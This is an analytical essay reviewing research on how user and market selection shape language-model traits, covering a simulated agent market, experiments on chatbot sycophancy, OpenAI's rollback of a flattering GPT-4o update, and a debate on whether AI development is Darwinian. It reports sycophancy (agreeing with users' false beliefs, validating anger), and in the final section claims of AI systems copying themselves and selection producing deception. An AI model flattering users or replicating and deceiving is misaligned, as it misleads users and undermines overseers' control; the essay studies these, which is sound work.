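Researchers can more easily tell what a market selects for when they set the prices themselves. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues did this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (October 2026), using populations of 20 AI agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong.

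In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and writing was free. In the token market, a wrong answer cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token it wrote. A new agent replaced any agent whose balance fell below zero. The researchers made the new agent's prompt by picking one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having Claude rewrite its prompt with some variation.

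A new agent inherited only the rewritten prompt. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model knew the payment rules, and the agents had no memory and received no feedback, so they couldn't work out a strategy.

Rewriting might itself push prompts in some direction, so the researchers added a neutral condition with no money. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and rewritten prompts from randomly chosen agents replaced theirs. They ran each of the three conditions ten times.

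| Condition | Accuracy, first round to last | Tokens per answer, first round to last |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The changes in the neutral condition were not statistically significant, but they were large enough to suggest that rewriting tended to make prompts more elaborate. In the Price equation, that tendency would belong to the copying part. Selection still had a clear effect. Compared with the neutral condition, final accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market, and both accuracy and token use were significantly lower in the token market. Token use also rose in the accuracy market, but not significantly more than in the neutral condition, so rewriting alone might account for that rise.

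The token market selected for brevity because every token cost money. It didn't select for wrong answers, since they earned as much as right ones. Accuracy still fell because inaccuracy was linked to brevity. The model is better at arithmetic when it writes out its working. Across 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition, so selection hadn't created it.

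An inherited instruction in a prompt can have two effects, only one of which helps it spread. In the token market, some agents ended up with the instruction "You are a silent calculator". Such an instruction saves tokens but makes the arithmetic less accurate, and only the saving could have helped it spread. If it has a function, it is to save tokens. In the accuracy market, prompts included "Double-check your calculations", which uses more tokens but improves the answers, and only the better answers could have helped that instruction spread.

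Market selection doesn't give every phrase in a successful prompt a function. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. Anything else in the founder's prompt could have spread along with the instruction to be brief.

Pilgrim and colleagues meant to show that selection can produce such changes, not to estimate how often it does so in real markets. They built in the bankruptcies and the copying of profitable prompts, and they chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy depends on writing out the working. The agents didn't trade or communicate, and neither market charged for both errors and tokens. Most unrealistically, agents in the token market were still paid when 90% of their answers were wrong. Customers who checked the answers would presumably have left. At the end, the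 average agent in that market was still spending 160 units on tokens to earn 100. A real business would have had to raise its prices or close.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, from April 2026, studies a similar problem without using any language models. It represents each model as a set of beliefs, and gives each belief a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world. Models with better scores leave more copies, and true value doesn't directly affect their success. When scores and values were unrelated, about a quarter of the possible beliefs scored well but did harm, and selection raised their share to about 35%. Harm is a linked trait there, as inaccuracy is in the token market. But the simulation assumes that beliefs act independently, that every model has the same number of them and that all evaluators judge alike. The strength of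 the link between scores and values was also chosen by hand. In the token market, the link between brevity and error came from a working language model, so that market is better evidence that selection for a useful trait can bring an unwanted one with it.

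## Has agreeableness been kept because users reward it?

Users' approval can explain why chatbots are agreeable only if people prefer agreeable models and developers have acted on that preference. Good evidence shows that people prefer them, up to a point. The evidence about developers is more limited, and much of it comes from OpenAI's account of a single update that went wrong.

### Taking the user's side

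*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants read a dispute from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who is in the wrong, and imagined being the person the forum had ruled against. They then read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised what they had done.

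People rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more. In both the live experiment and the first imagined one, they also rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions.

One of the experiments also varied tone, making some replies sound like a close friend and others like a machine. The friendly tone had no significant effect of its own on quality ratings or willingness to return. Friendliness and agreement usually come together, but here people seem to have rewarded the agreement rather than the friendliness.

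However, Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain in the 2025 preprint of the same name that they instructed the live chatbot to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They included no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some participants may just have disliked being condemned. Participants also only said they would come back, and nobody checked whether they did.

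Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They had 500 people describe a personal problem and discuss it briefly with three chatbots, labelled only A, B and C. All three ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. One supported the user's views, another challenged them, and the third stayed neutral. A second step removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

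When participants were asked which of three chatbots they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one and the rest chose one of the other two. If they had chosen at random, about a third would have picked the sycophantic one. Those who picked it were more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. So they seem to have preferred it because of how its agreement made them feel.

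The appeal also lasted beyond one conversation. In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, those assigned a sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful than those assigned a neutral or challenging one did. They also felt increasingly understood, although the chatbot kept no memory between sessions. They were not significantly less likely to drop out, but this is a weak test of whether agreement keeps people coming back, because the researchers paid a bonus to anyone who finished.

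### How much agreement people want

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a chatbot can be too agreeable for people. Each of their 1,510 participants made ten decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how to invest some money. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For most of the decisions, they then talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding.

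The ordinary version of the chatbot imitated products like ChatGPT, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. The other version had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning, which raised the share to 77%. Participants rated this version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, a choice that the researchers honoured for a random 1% of participants. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant, but they count against the idea that people always want more agreement.

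The experiments are consistent with each other if people want roughly as much agreement as ordinary chatbots already provide. Cheng's sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and people preferred it to one that condemned them. Conlon and Schwardmann made an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic, and people liked it slightly less. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have matched their models to users' tastes. But someone deciding how to invest may want less reassurance than someone who has fallen out with a friend, and none of these experiments compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one in personal disputes.

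If people do prefer a moderate level of agreeableness, selection by users would keep it steady. Biologists call this stabilising selection. Suppose three versions of a chatbot support the user with 50%, 60% and 70% of their arguments, and leave 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0 copies respectively. The two extremes do equally badly, so the covariance between agreeableness and success is zero. The average would stay at 60%, even though users were selecting against both extremes.

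Some users notice the flattery and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. Users tested the chatbot with deliberately bad ideas, or asked the same question in two ways to see whether its answer followed their wording. Some switched to a competitor, and others stopped using AI for emotional matters. But some valued the validation, particularly people dealing with trauma or isolation. The researchers estimated that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy and about 9% expressed serious concerns. These are rough keyword counts from posts found by searching for words related to sycophancy, so they don't show what typical users think.

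About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions to make ChatGPT less flattering. Users who solve the problem this way may weaken selection against flattery, because they remain customers and would look much like people who were happy with the original model in the company's usage figures.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of users' ratings influencing a model's agreeableness is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. In its account of 2 May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several rewards, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The balance between these rewards determines how the model behaves. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations.

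Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for illustration, that the main reward scores a plain answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while the ratings reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total and the ratings for 20%, the plain answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and training starts to reinforce flattery even though both rewards still give each answer the same score as before.

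The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour also generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because test users had responded well to it.

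The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The withdrawn version had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had not intended this, and the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

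The episode included a real choice between two versions, and users' approval helped the more sycophantic one win. It's less clear that users approved of the sycophancy itself. The update changed several things at once, and OpenAI says its comparison tests didn't measure sycophancy in enough detail. The company thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies, but it doesn't report a comparison with a version trained without them. Meta's experiment with heart reactions did have such a comparison, but it found a more positive tone, which is not the same as siding with people who are wrong.

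OpenAI also withdrew the update. If it built no later models from that version, none inherited the extra sycophancy. (Whether a rollback removes a function that a trait already has is a separate question.) The episode is therefore evidence that user approval can lead to the release of a more sycophantic model, but not that it explains why later models are agreeable.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to block a release over the model's behaviour even when users liked it. In its first statement about the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction may not be enough, because people in the three-week study were still rating the sycophantic chatbot more highly at the end. A test that directly penalises sycophancy seems more likely to work,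 and would itself select against the trait.

### What happened to GPT-4o afterwards

The restored version of GPT-4o was still known for its people-pleasing style. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had become attached to it.

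OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure probably understates its appeal, since the company had restored it only for paying subscribers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users revolted again, partly because they found the newer model cold. OpenAI went ahead this time, although *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that GPT-4o would remain available through the API, which lets developers use the models in their own software.

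GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for about six more months because users wanted it. Its agreeable manner was probably one reason they did, though people can also become attached to a model because they are used to it or like how it writes. The extra months do little to give that manner a function on Garson's theory, because GPT-4o didn't outlast its competitors. Three other older models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, left ChatGPT on the same day. GPT-4o also didn't displace GPT-5, which remained available alongside it.

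GPT-4o may have had more influence through its successors. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that feedback from users who liked the model's conversational style and warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If GPT-4o had been colder, those users would presumably have missed its warmth less, and the later models might have been colder too. This dependence could meet Millikan's test for copying, even if the warmth was passed on through users' complaints and OpenAI's response to them.

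But OpenAI was describing warmth, and a warm model can still tell people that they are wrong. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, participants preferred GPT-5.2 and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to ask for it again. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.2 also moved people away from their initial leanings at least as much as GPT-4o did. Perhaps OpenAI kept some of what people liked about GPT-4o without making its successor more sycophantic. OpenAI has also let users choose a style, such as "Friendly", and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm, so people who want a warmer chatbot can have one without OpenAI changing everyone's.

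### Fifty-four models by release date

If market success had been increasing agreeableness, newer models should on average be more agreeable than older ones. To test this, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 further models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each message described one of the 30 decisions from their experiment and said which way the user was leaning. Every decision appeared twice, once with each leaning. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each reply.

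Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 sycophancy has risen only slightly, and the trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Even if the trend is real, the average model would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the version that participants liked less. Separate ratings of flattery and of agreement showed no significant trend either.

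This is the most direct evidence on whether markets are making models more agreeable, and it suggests they haven't done so noticeably since 2024. It also fits poorly with the simple theory that each generation flatters more than the last because users reward agreement and companies supply more of it.

However, the test could have missed a modest rise. It covered economic decisions, whereas the strongest evidence that people like sycophancy comes from personal problems. A model could have become much more willing to take a user's side in a quarrel without changing its advice about savings. The researchers also asked for replies of about two sentences, which left little room for arguments. About a quarter of the replies contained no countable arguments, and the researchers scored these as 50% supportive. This scoring could make the models look more alike than they are, and could make some early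 models look less sycophantic if they offered fewer arguments.

The 54 models also come from more than one lineage, and the trend counts each model once, although some have far more users than others. The study doesn't show which candidates each company rejected, or whether the more agreeable models were more successful. Users might be pushing agreeableness up while developers train it back down, or users might prefer a moderate level. In either case, a graph of released models would show little change.

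Every model in the sample was sycophantic, which makes it harder to argue that sycophancy has a function, because Millikan's account requires competitors that lack the trait. The argument would have to compare more and less sycophantic models, or find competitors without the trait among candidates that companies never released. The models did differ in degree, and 65% of them were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. But nobody has shown that those differences affected which models companies kept or built on.

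### Other sources of agreeableness

Models may have learned to agree from human writing. People soften unwelcome truths and tell white lies to avoid hurting one another, and models train on large amounts of their writing. If this is the main source, a new model would be agreeable whether or not its predecessor had been popular. It would also explain why models from eight companies all tend to be agreeable.

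The preferences of paid raters could also explain agreeableness. Developers often hire people to compare a model's answers, and train the model to produce the kind these people prefer. If raters favour answers that agree with them, training will reinforce agreement before any customer has used the model. This would still be selection for pleasing people, but those people would be the company's contractors, and the selection would not depend on the model's success in the market.

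Some Reddit users think that companies make chatbots agreeable on purpose. One user in Noshin and colleagues' study pointed to what they said was an old GPT-4o system prompt, which told the model to match the user's tone and mood. If the developer wanted the model to mirror its users, some of the model's agreeableness would be intended. OpenAI has said it opposes sycophancy, which suggests that it did not want more extreme agreeableness, but a developer trying to make a model pleasant can easily make it sycophantic by accident.

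Training for warmth is one way to cross it. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations. The new replies were meant to be as accurate as the originals, so that the models would learn only a way of speaking.

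The warm models nevertheless made more mistakes. On questions about general knowledge, medicine, conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, their error rate averaged 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and to 12.1 points when the user also expressed emotion.

The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, to check whether any fine-tuning would have done this. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and they generally made fewer mistakes than the warm ones. The warm models mostly did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't just made them less capable. Training the models to be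 warm seems to have also made them more sycophantic.

In a commercial model, sycophancy could therefore be a linked trait. A company might make its chatbot warm because people like warmth, and as a result the chatbot might also agree with users' false beliefs. Pleasing users could then be a function of the warmth but not of the sycophancy.

The preference experiments give some reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. Cheng found that taking people's side made a significant difference to whether they would return, but a friendly tone didn't. Ibrahim's three chatbots had the same instructions about tone, and people still favoured the one that agreed with them. So a company that trains directly on users' ratings may be selecting for agreement itself, while one that trains for warmth because its specification asks for it may get agreement as a side effect. A company can do both, and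 users of the finished model can't tell how much of its agreeableness came from each.

How people use chatbots also suggests that agreement is not the main reason chatbots succeed. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants asked for AI help more often on complex decisions and those with a correct answer, and less often on moral ones. They tended to ask for help where they later found it useful. If usefulness mostly determines which models succeed, a widely used model's sycophancy may have spread along with its competence.

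### The record that would settle it

The experiments show that people often prefer a chatbot that takes their side, and OpenAI's account shows that users' approval helped a more sycophantic update get released. Such approval could plausibly explain how agreeable today's models are, but nobody has shown that it does. That would require records of the versions companies rejected as well as those they released.

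Suppose a company scored every candidate model for agreeableness on the same set of questions, including personal ones, before deciding which to release. The invented figures below are the share of arguments that support the user.

| What is happening | Candidates' average | Released model | Next candidates' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users favour agreement, and later training reduces it | 60% | 64% | 60% |
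| Users favour a middling level | 60% | 60%, while candidates at 50% and 70% lose | 60% |
| Users don't care, and the recipe keeps producing the same level | 60% | 60% on average, with no pattern in which candidates lose | 60% |

If these patterns repeated, someone who tested only the released models would see a flat line in all three cases. Testing the rejected candidates too would show that users' preferences affect which model wins in the first two cases but not in the third.

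The company would also need to record why it chose each winner and what it used to build the next version. If later training took 4 points off whatever level of agreeableness a model started with, a less agreeable winner would have had less agreeable successors, and the trait would be copied. But if the training brought every model to 60% regardless of where it started, users' choices could not explain the next version's level.

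An experiment could separate agreeableness from the traits that come with it. A company could train pairs of candidate models that differ in how often they side with the user but are as similar as possible in warmth and in accuracy on other questions, and test them on users for several months. It could then build a successor from each model in the same way and compare the successors. OpenAI already compares new versions on users, and in 2025 it committed to measuring sycophancy before each release, so it may have some of the necessary data. The styles that ChatGPT users choose could provide more, especially if OpenAI records which ones they keep.

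## Can selection made through human choices create functions nobody intended?

Suppose a company's records did show that its chatbot flatters users because users liked earlier versions that flattered. A sceptic could still object that models don't breed. People decide to make every copy of a model, so any function its traits have must come from what those people wanted. On this view, flattery has an intended function if they wanted it and no function if they didn't.

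The sceptic is broadly right about where commercial models come from, but a decision to copy a model can explain why another model exists without explaining why it has a particular trait. Someone who buys the cheapest house on a street may end up with damp walls they didn't want, even if the damp is why the house was cheap. Similarly, a company that releases whichever candidate gets the best ratings may end up with a flattering model it didn't want, even if the flattery is why that model was rated best.

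### What the developer wants, knows or misses

Sometimes the developer wants the trait. A company may believe that praise helps students learn, and so want its tutoring chatbot to praise them. If praise does help, and the company keeps the versions that praise students for that reason, then intention and selection both give the praise the function of helping students learn.

The function a company intends praise to have can differ from the function it gets through selection if the company is wrong about what praise does. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, imagines pigeon breeders who select for long tails because they wrongly believe that a long tail makes a pigeon fly faster. As an artefact, the tail has the function of making the pigeon fly faster. Its biological function has to be something it actually does, which is to fool people into thinking it useful.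 Similarly, praise might only make students feel that they are learning, and the company might keep it because students report having learned a lot. So even a developer who wants a trait can give it a function they didn't intend.

Sometimes a developer knows about a trait, would rather be without it, and keeps it anyway. Whether the trait has a function depends on why the developer keeps it. If a company tolerates flattery in its best programming model only because the model programs well, the flattery is a linked trait without a function. But if the company removes the flattery, finds that people use the chatbot less, and puts it back, the flattery is there because it increases use, and it could pass the tests of copying, contrast and cause.

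It is less clear that this function would be unintended. Someone who leaves a fallen tree across a stream so they can walk over it intends the tree to serve as a bridge, even though they didn't put it there. Likewise, once the company leaves the flattery in place to keep people using the chatbot, it is using flattery as a means, even if it does so reluctantly and didn't set out to create it. Such a case does little to answer the sceptic. It might do more if one team in the company knew that flattery raised usage, while the team choosing the release saw only the usage figures.

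The strongest case for an unintended function is one where a developer picks the better-scoring candidate without knowing what raised its score. OpenAI made roughly this kind of choice when it released a GPT-4o update that test users liked but that it had not tested for sycophancy. Suppose candidate A has an average rating of 7.0 and candidate B has 7.2. B flatters more, and would be rated 6.8 if it flattered only as much as A. The company releases B and fine-tunes the next version from it. Nobody at the company decided in favour of flattery, but B would have lost without the extra flattery. If the next version flatters because B did, its flattery passes all three tests, none of which depends on what the people choosing intended.

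Selection in nature often works through choices too. A mating display spreads because potential mates choose the animals that perform it, and its function is to attract them whether or not they understand what they are responding to. Unlike other animals, people could investigate what they are responding to, but being able to discover a trait's function doesn't mean they intended it.

Selection involves even less intention when a rule determines the choice. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, nobody chose which individual agents to keep once the researchers had written the rules. A company that automated its choices in a similar way might not know which traits would come to matter.

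A trait could gain a function while the developer was trying to remove it. Griffiths argues that a trait can have a function without spreading, as long as its effect helps explain why any individuals still have it. His example is a standard model in biology in which some animals fight over food and others back down. As fighters enter the population, the share that backs down falls, but it doesn't reach zero, because animals that back down avoid injury. Avoiding injury is therefore a function of backing down. Suppose a company's training cut flattery from 40% of replies to 15%, and a reward based on users' ratings kept it from falling further. Pleasing users could then be a function of the remaining flattery.

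### Tools that nobody fully understood

Griffiths argues that artefacts can have functions nobody intended. He thinks the simplest theory, that an artefact's function is whatever its designer or user means it to do, fails for societies with simple technology, where people improve tools by trial and error over many generations. Suppose they try several shapes for a tool, and one works better because it is better balanced. People copy that shape more often and it becomes standard, perhaps without anyone noticing that balance is why it works better. Griffiths holds that balancing the tool is a proper function of the shape, because the balance explains why the shape is common.

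Like a developer who chooses by score, the toolmakers can tell which tool works better but not why. But they want a tool that works, and balance helps it work, whereas flattery may raise a chatbot's ratings while making its advice worse. Griffiths measures an artefact's fitness by its tendency to get copied rather than by how well it does its job, but he adds that its traits contribute to its getting copied by helping it do its intended job. So although his measure of fitness seems to allow flattery a function, flattery that made a chatbot worse at its job would have no function as part of an artefact. It could only have the other sort of function, like that of the tail that gets pigeons bred by fooling people.

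Griffiths doesn't discuss whether something that is entirely an artefact can have this other sort of function, but he concludes that wherever there is selection there is purpose, which suggests that it can. He also accepts that a function may benefit something other than the thing that has the trait. The galls on an oak tree, for instance, have a function for the wasps whose genes produce them but not for the tree. Similarly, a trait that got models copied could have a function without benefiting the company.

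Griffiths extends selection in deliberate design to alternatives that exist only in the designer's mind. Maori canoe builders chose among the designs they could think of, which didn't include the winged keel. This also allows a feature to have a function that it has never performed. The tapered tail of an old racing car was for reducing drag, although it did so only in the designer's mistaken picture of the world. Selection among imagined designs can't explain unintended functions, because designers can only compare the effects that occur to them. If flattery has a function that nobody thought of, that function must come from trials of actual models.

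The philosophers Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes also cite features that have never worked in their challenge to etiological theories. Artiga illustrates the problem in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*. The first zipper was for fastening clothes before anyone had copied one, and an amulet against the evil eye is for warding it off although no amulet ever has. Neither has successful ancestors, so their functions must come from somewhere else. Griffiths could reply by appealing to imagined success, and Millikan by appealing to functions derived from the maker's intentions. But even if those replies fail, the challenge shows only that an artefact can have a function without a history of selection. The flattering chatbot raises the converse question of whether a history of selection can give a trait a function that nobody intended.

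Artiga leaves some room for functions nobody intended. A totem pole can strengthen a tribe's sense of identity without anyone intending it, which sociologists call a latent function. On Artiga's theory, an effect is a paradigm case of an artefact's function if it meets two conditions. People must have reproduced artefacts of that type partly because they had the effect, and someone in control must design, make or use this one to get it. If nobody wanted a model to flatter users, its flattery would meet only the first condition, so it would be a marginal case at best. Artiga also argues against a sharp line between organisms and artefacts, since people have directed the evolution of roses for centuries. Language models also seem to fall between the two, since people make them but training gives them many traits that nobody designed.

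Beth Preston doubts that biology's concepts apply so easily to artefacts. In *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective*, she argues that selection doesn't pick out proper functions correctly and that fitness has no counterpart in human culture. Fitness is hard to define for chatbots, because one model could have the most running copies, another the highest revenue and a third the most successors. But a general measure of fitness may not be necessary. In the example of the two candidates, it was enough to know which one the company built on and whether flattery determined the choice.

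Preston would instead study how people reproduce and use things. If a thing can get a function just because people copy it for some use, without any competition, then flattery could have a function even if every model had always flattered. But users' intentions would then matter more. Some people turn to a chatbot because they want validation, so they intend a use for its flattery that the developer did not. People who merely give a pleasant reply a thumbs-up, however, may have no wish about how later models should behave.

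### Functions from present use

Training arranges the internal parts of a language model, and its engineers often don't know what a given part does. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of these opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions. Engineers can't intend a part to do something if they have no beliefs about how it works. If Hurshman is right, the sceptic can't trace every function in a model back to an intention. Flattery is a behaviour of the whole model and easier to notice than an internal part, so the argument applies to flattery only until someone checks what flattery does.

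Contrary to Hurshman, the abstract proposes "deployment functions". An AI system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. Whatever a part of the system does to help is then that part's function, whether or not anyone knows about it. For example, ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but on this view forming them was still the minerals' function, because that is how the concrete served its purpose.

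This gives the sceptic a stronger position. If a firm deploys a chatbot to keep people company, and flattery helps with that, the flattery gets a function from the firm's intentions even if nobody there has noticed it. The model's history doesn't matter. If another firm uses the same model to check tax returns, agreeing with a customer's mistakes doesn't help, so the flattery has no such function there.

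The main argument for deployment functions is that they fit what researchers want to explain. The proposal is meant to settle what a model's internal states represent, and researchers who attribute representations to those states usually want to predict failures, fix faults and make the model better at what people now use it for. For example, a chatbot may have learned to predict the next word but now be used to answer factual questions. How its parts help it answer questions then seems more relevant than what they contributed in training.

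An etiologist can accept much of this. Present use may well be the better guide to what a part of a model represents, but it doesn't explain why the part is there. The Roman concrete example doesn't support present use over history either. If builders kept using the recipe because their harbours lasted, the plates helped to get it copied, so forming them could also be a proper function on Griffiths's or Millikan's theory. Present-use and historical theories would then differ only about the first batch of concrete.

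They would also disagree about a company that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a company wants accurate answers and chooses between versions by users' ratings, which it takes as a sign of accuracy, but ends up with a version that flatters people and makes more mistakes. If people use the chatbot to get facts, the flattery contributes nothing to that use and has no deployment function. On the etiological theory, it can still have the function of pleasing the people who give the ratings. This matters to the company because if it trains the flattery out but keeps choosing by ratings, the flattery will probably return. Researchers who want to predict failures may therefore need the history that the theory of deployment functions leaves out.

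Deployment functions also make malfunction hard to explain. A part has a deployment function only if it contributes to what people use the system for, so a part that can't contribute seems to have no function to fail at. According to the abstract, a part malfunctions when it doesn't make its characteristic contribution. But a part's characteristic contribution presumably depends on what it, or others like it, did in the past, which makes history relevant again.

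### Is AI development Darwinian?

A sceptic might instead deny that AI development is a Darwinian process at all. Researchers have debated this since 2023, mainly because they disagree about whether evolution could make AI dangerous.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, started the debate with his paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must inherit the traits that caused the difference. Hendrycks (2024) sums up the argument in lecture slides: evolution by natural selection produces selfish behaviour, natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and so future AI agents will have selfish tendencies. He expects competition to drive this, as companies and governments hand more decisions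 to whichever agents are most effective.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfish AI follows. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which processes range from paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution to marginal ones. Paradigm cases have many small variations and reliable inheritance from a few parents. In AI development, by contrast, changes can come in large leaps and companies borrow from one another. Most importantly, people with foresight direct both what varies and what survives.

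Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI models to domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. Many dogs are meek, despite their breeds' long history of selection, because breeders kept the meek ones. Whether domestication produces safe animals depends on what breeders want. They have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Competition doesn't always favour dangerous products either. Air travel has become safer in a competitive market because passengers and regulators demand safety.

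In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry made a similar distinction in *PNAS*. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction in "breeder" scenarios, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. They warn that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems, and that current trends are pushing AI towards open-ended evolution.

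In May 2026, Maarten Boudry argued in the Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he also discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the better ones get to produce successors. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that the process is still breeding, because people wrote the coding tests that determine which agents succeed.

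They also disagree about what happens after release. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights, and that platforms may select for engagement even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops without a central plan, often without realising it. He accepts that selection for engagement could do harm, as tobacco companies did by making cigarettes more addictive, but thinks the harm would come from human aims such as profit. There is some evidence that selection for engagement can bring unwanted traits. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by El and Zou in which agents fine-tuned to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting also behaved more harmfully.

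In July 2026, *PNAS* published Boudry's letter *Domesticated, not feral* and a reply to it. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders of complex AI will be able to judge only its outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, which could allow a change from breeding to an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it.

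In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders have always judged animals by their outward traits, without understanding genetics. He also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception works. Genes can have "interests" in a loose sense because their effects help determine how many copies of them are made.

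The two sides agree that evolution without human control would be dangerous, but disagree about how close AI is to it. They mainly have in mind selfish traits, such as a drive to survive or dominate. Flattery needn't be selfish in that sense, and selection by human breeders could easily favour it. Boudry himself says that companies, regulators and consumers have pressed for AI that is helpful and cooperative, to the point of being annoyingly sycophantic. This explains sycophancy by selection, though it is a passing remark and not a study of how models became that way.

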